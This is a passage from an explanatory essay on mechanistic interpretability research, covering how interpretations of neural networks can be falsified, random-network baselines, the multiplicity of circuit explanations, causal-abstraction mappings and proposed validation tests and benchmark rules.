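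ARC's challenge falls between these groups, since the weights are trained but the input distribution is known exactly. Astra's results make it plausible that an AI system could analyse the 432-parameter network further than people have. But passing a problem in that test doesn't show that a system can beat sampling with the same amount of compute, and finding an explanation may take far more computation than using it.

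The main uncertainty for larger networks is also how hard explanations are to find. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, considers it very likely that good explanations exist for whatever networks do. He gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

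## Can an interpretation be refuted when many fit equally well?

A test can show that an interpretation is wrong even if no test picks out a single right one. Interpretations can be hard to judge for two reasons. Some are unfalsifiable, meaning they are so vague that no result could contradict them, and the remedy is to state them more precisely. Others make clear predictions but are non-unique, because incompatible interpretations pass the same tests. The remedy then is to find a test for which their predictions differ.

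The claim that the neuron in the maximum network "helps to compare the inputs" can't be falsified until someone specifies what helping means. The interchange intervention in the first section refuted the more specific claim that the neuron is a yes-or-no flag. The two accounts of the α family that got a perfect grade from compact proofs are also falsifiable, but that test didn't distinguish between them.

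### From a vague claim to a testable one

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition and appealing pictures. They show how to improve a claim about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as curves.

| Version of the claim | What could count against it |
|---|---|
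| Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | Nothing, because "foundation" has no clear meaning |
| If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons | Finding none, though finding some would prove little |
| If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | Accuracy that doesn't fall |
| Ablating curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective they are. If networks rely more on patterns spread across neurons, ablating those patterns should do more damage | Results that fit the rival claim better |

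The last version is the most useful because it includes a rival interpretation and an experiment that could favour either one. This helps with non-uniqueness as well as vagueness.

Leavitt and Morcos had also tested a related claim, that networks need neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. They trained networks with a penalty on such neurons, because ablating a neuron in a finished network doesn't show whether the network had to learn it. Reducing these neurons did little harm to performance, and some networks performed better.

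### Testing a method on a network with nothing to find

A method can also produce unfalsifiable results if it gives a convincing answer whatever the network does. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 experiment on saliency methods, which make maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. Many of the methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones. The maps also often resembled the output of an edge detector, which has no access to the classifier.

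*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this kind of check into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights. Researchers run the same method on the trained network and on B random ones, count the number k of random networks that score at least as well, and calculate

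p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper applied this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed the test.

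The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures how much the trained layers add. In another experiment with the language model Pythia-160m, the researchers kept the trained word representations and randomised only the later layers. Probes for a place's location did clearly better on the final layers of the trained model than on the random ones.

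Passing the test is a low bar. It removes explanations that would look equally good for a network that had learned nothing, but it can't choose between several explanations that all depend on training.

### How many interpretations can one network have?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria.

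One of their networks computes the XOR of two inputs and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for circuits by deleting every possible combination of parts and checking whether the rest still computed XOR. For each circuit that did, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations.

A smaller network shows how one circuit can have two readings. It has three neurons:

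u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), v = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), w = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

out = (1 + 2u − 5v − w)/3

| Inputs | u | v | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One person might read u as "at least one input is 1" and v as "both are 1", and conclude that the network outputs 1 when u is on and v is off. Another might count u as on only when it reaches 2. On this reading, u and v both mean "both inputs are 1", w means "neither is 1", and the network outputs 1 when all three are off. Both readings fit every neuron on every input.

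An interchange intervention refutes the second reading. When the base input is (0, 1) and u is set to 0, its value on (0, 0), the output falls from 1 to 1/3, which is closer to 0 than to 1. The first reading predicts this because u has gone from on to off. On the second reading, u was already off, so the output should have stayed at 1.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in their trained XOR network that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had about 536 interpretations each on average, 45,543 in total. The researchers also started from two XOR algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. This test is stricter, but 159 alignments between neurons and steps passed it perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

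Two algorithms can both pass because each alignment is tested only on the neurons it uses. If one alignment uses the first two neurons in a layer and another uses the third, swapping the third neuron's activation can't count against the first alignment.

The totals are only a rough guide to the number of distinct explanations. A working circuit often still works with a harmless connection added, so many of the 85 circuits are probably near-copies of one another. The totals may also miss some explanations, because the search for readings did not consider gates spread over several neurons and the 159 alignments come from only two algorithms. Stricter counting would change the totals, but it would have to rule out almost all of these explanations to leave only one.

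The same search also shows that interpretations can be refuted. The network has 18 connections, so there are up to 262,144 ways to choose which to keep. The test rejected nearly all of these candidates, but 85 circuits passed, which is far too many to single out one interpretation.

#### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on different logic gates and varied the number of neurons in each of the two hidden layers.

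| Search | Median found with 2 neurons per layer | Median found with 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits first, then readings | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithms first, then alignments | 8 | 3,700 |

The first row gives a lower bound, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to save time. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, with no further significant change beyond about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks. But the networks in this experiment had only three neurons per hidden layer, so the result is weak evidence of how far the number would fall in a large model.

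The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search all of it, so they searched only its last few layers, which are about the size of the XOR network. They found 3,209 working circuits there. Each can be combined with all the earlier layers to form a working circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209. This shows that realistic data don't remove the problem. It is weaker evidence that the problem persists in larger networks, because the part they searched was still tiny.

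Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one. They also ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected merely because it needs one more node.

### When the mapping does the work

The alignments above assign each step of an algorithm to particular neurons. Real networks may spread a step across many neurons, so researchers often allow more flexible mappings. They re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between two inputs, and convert the result back. If the network's output then changes as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. This method is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents as a way to avoid "just-so" stories in interpretability.

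Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this safeguard fails if the mapping can be anything. Any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer has different activations for every input.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
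- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because an unrestricted mapping can act as a lookup table. Each layer holds enough information to recover the input, so the mapping can calculate the algorithm's intermediate values itself. After a swap, the mapping can look up the answer the algorithm would give and convert it into activations that make the network produce that answer, so the network only has to preserve the input and pass on a result.

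The experiments show that trained mappings can do something similar. In one task, the network has to tell whether two pairs of items are alike in the same way, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With linear mappings, the alignment got much worse in the network's third layer, which seems to show where the network stops representing the separate comparisons. With more powerful mappings, the alignment was nearly perfect in every layer, so this finding disappeared. The most powerful mapping predicted the result of more than 80% of interventions even for an untrained network.

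On the indirect object task, powerful mappings reached 100% for untrained Pythia language models. These models can't do the task, so the mappings must have learned it. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

The problem has limits in practice. The mapping had low accuracy on test sentences with names that weren't in its training data, so it had probably memorised facts about particular names. In the pair-matching task, no mapping did better than about 50% for an algorithm that first copies one of the items. Sutter and colleagues suspect that a more powerful mapping would have succeeded, but proving that a mapping exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

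#### Restricting the mapping

The obvious reply is to allow only linear mappings. These gave a clearly more informative result for the largest Pythia model in the study. During training, their success followed the model's accuracy fairly closely, whereas an eight-layer non-linear mapping was almost perfect from the start.

But restricting mappings to linear ones assumes that networks store features linearly, which may be false for some features. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend them only when researchers have reason to believe the features of interest are linear. Tests on unseen values and on random networks don't assume linearity, so they are useful in either case.

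### How much depends on the analyst?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measured how much reasonable choices of settings affect the circuit that a search finds. The study searched for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings. The settings, which all came from published software, included the search method, the kind of ablation and the measure of success.

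A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and main layers, like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, while the second most common, at 28.5%, placed it in late layers.

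Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. The statements differed 27.5% of the time between circuits with the same number of edges, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of matching sizes, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model. But agreeing on one setting wouldn't solve the problem, because even using the same measure of success, which helped most, left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement.

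These circuits probably don't fit equally well. About a third had only ten edges, and circuits of this size were right on only about half of the examples, while the largest were right on about 95%. After correction for chance, pairs of circuits showed almost no agreement about which examples they got right. Makou and colleagues, by contrast, found circuits that were largely interchangeable. Mahale's results are good evidence that one circuit from one choice of settings is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that GPT-2 has many equally good explanations.

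The study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the surviving circuits came from a single measure of success. Mahale proposes accepting a claim only if a large share of defensible settings lead to it, with 80% as the lowest threshold. This is a sensible check on reliability, but a method that attributed behavior to the early layers of every model would pass it, even when that was wrong.

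### Does an interpretation need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation only has to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Likewise, an engineer who wants to predict or control a network may not care which of several explanations is true.

This works only if the explanations agree on the effect of whatever the engineer plans to do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which they disagree. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Each of the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} reproduces the output when everything outside it is set to zero. But if an engineer took {A} as the explanation and disabled A to stop the behaviour, the output would not change, because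 B would still copy X.

Further interventions show which circuit is right, whereas preferring the smallest doesn't help, because A and B play identical roles. Suppose X is 0 and someone sets A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Setting B to 1 instead refutes {A} in the same way, and only {A, B} predicts the output correctly under every intervention.

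Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that answer all of them correctly, or leave it unchanged. We knew what to ask in this example because we could see both routes in advance, but finding the interventions that separate rival explanations of a large network is an open problem. Until someone finds them, the paper recommends reporting every surviving explanation instead of picking one.

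Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue instead, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that a network's internal computations contain a unique explanation of its behaviour. They also make falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability. On their view, an interpretation has to match the network's states at every layer as well as its outputs. If they are right, better tests become more important, because researchers still need evidence that singles out the true explanation.

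### Checking every step

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose four tests, which they call axioms, for an interpretation written as a series of steps. The analyst has to supply functions that translate the network's activations into the interpretation's terms and back.

1. Run the network and the interpretation from the start up to a given step. Their states should match after translation.
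2. Check one step alone, starting from the network's own previous state. The results should match again.
3. Replace everything in the network up to a given step with the interpretation. The final output should stay the same.
4. Replace only one step. The output should again stay the same.

The first and third tests are included because small errors can build up over several steps. Each test allows some error, which the researchers estimate from sample inputs, so passing is not a proof.

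Palumbo and colleagues applied the tests to a small transformer trained on 2-SAT problems. Each problem has ten conditions, such as "x₀ or not x₂", and is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to five variables meets all of them. The transformer was 99.76% accurate. They concluded that its first layer collects the two parts of each condition, and that 34 neurons in the second layer then evaluate the conditions under different assignments. The transformer outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is on.

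Each neuron has two descriptions of what turns it on. In the simple one, the neuron is on if any choice on its list satisfies the problem. The other uses a decision tree, in which some choices can also help turn the neuron off.

| Error | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the transformer's answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Predicting which of the 34 neurons are on | 30.9% | 18.2% |

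A test of the answers alone would favor the simple lists, although the trees describe the neurons better. Even the trees are wrong fairly often, but the second row reports a strict test, in which one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as an error.

#### What counts as a match

The results also depend on which states count as the same. For the first layer, the error was about 85% if the two parts of each condition had to be in the right order, and close to zero if order didn't matter. Ignoring order is reasonable here, because "x₀ or x₁" means the same as "x₁ or x₀" and the second layer treats them almost identically.

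A second example is less clear. Palumbo and colleagues tested a well-known interpretation of a transformer that does modular addition. The interpretation matched the model almost perfectly when they treated states with the same later effects as equal, but essentially never when they compared the numbers in its second step to one decimal place. They acknowledge that the looser comparison makes the test of internal states less demanding.

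The translation functions need limits for the same reason as the mappings that Sutter and colleagues studied. If the functions are unrestricted and every layer preserves the input, a translation function could recover the input, run the interpretation on it and return the expected state. A function translating in the other direction could produce activations that lead to the right answer. Any interpretation with the right outputs would then pass all four tests.

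### When two interpretations count as one

Some interpretations that seem to compete differ only in wording. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the first section's two correct descriptions of the neuron in the maximum network are the same interpretation. The yes-or-no flag is a different interpretation, because a network could carry a flag without carrying the amount.

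Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva use examples to estimate whether two networks share one. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then check whether one network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. If there is no consistent difference, the two networks probably share an interpretation. The resulting score is near 1 for a shared interpretation and near 0 for different ones.

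They tested this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 trained variants of each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. Networks that shared an algorithm scored high. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged only 0.01. The score therefore reflects how similar two algorithms are, not only whether they match.

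This is a good way to find networks that work alike, but it doesn't reveal their shared interpretation. It also relies on linear comparisons of activations, so it could miss similarities that only a non-linear comparison would detect.

### Scoring without a single answer key

Even when a network's designer knows the mechanism, a fair benchmark has to compare interpretations by their predictions, including predictions about interventions, rather than their wording.

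The XOR network with neurons u, v and w is small enough to test exhaustively. Interchange interventions can give u three values and v and w two each, so there are 12 combinations. The reading in which u means "at least one input is 1" predicts the output correctly for all 12, counting anything above 0.5 as 1. The reading in which u means "both inputs are 1" is wrong on four. In a third reading, u counts the inputs that are 1, and the network outputs 1 if the count is at least one and v is off. This reading is also right on all 12, so it should get full credit even if the designer described u differently.

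A larger benchmark would need some further rules:

- Every interpretation has to answer the same questions, including questions about components that it leaves out. Leaving a component out should count as a prediction that changing it has no effect. Otherwise, two incompatible interpretations can each pass by being tested only on their own neurons.
- The benchmark should fix the allowed mappings in advance and test them on values that nobody used to fit them. If the same kind of mapping also succeeds on random networks, its success on the trained network should earn no credit.
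- The designers should submit some false interpretations of their own and report how many pass. If many do, the questions are too easy.
- A method may return several interpretations, but it should lose credit for each false one.

When a network has too many possible interventions to try them all, a verifier could sometimes replace sampling. Hadad and colleagues already do this for circuits by proving patching robustness. The same approach could check an interpretation's predictions if someone can write the interpretation as a program the verifier can handle.

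Under such a rule, two interpretations that agree on every listed intervention get the same score, even if they describe different algorithms. If someone finds an intervention on which they differ, the benchmark should include it. If no possible intervention would separate them, there are no grounds for marking either one wrong.
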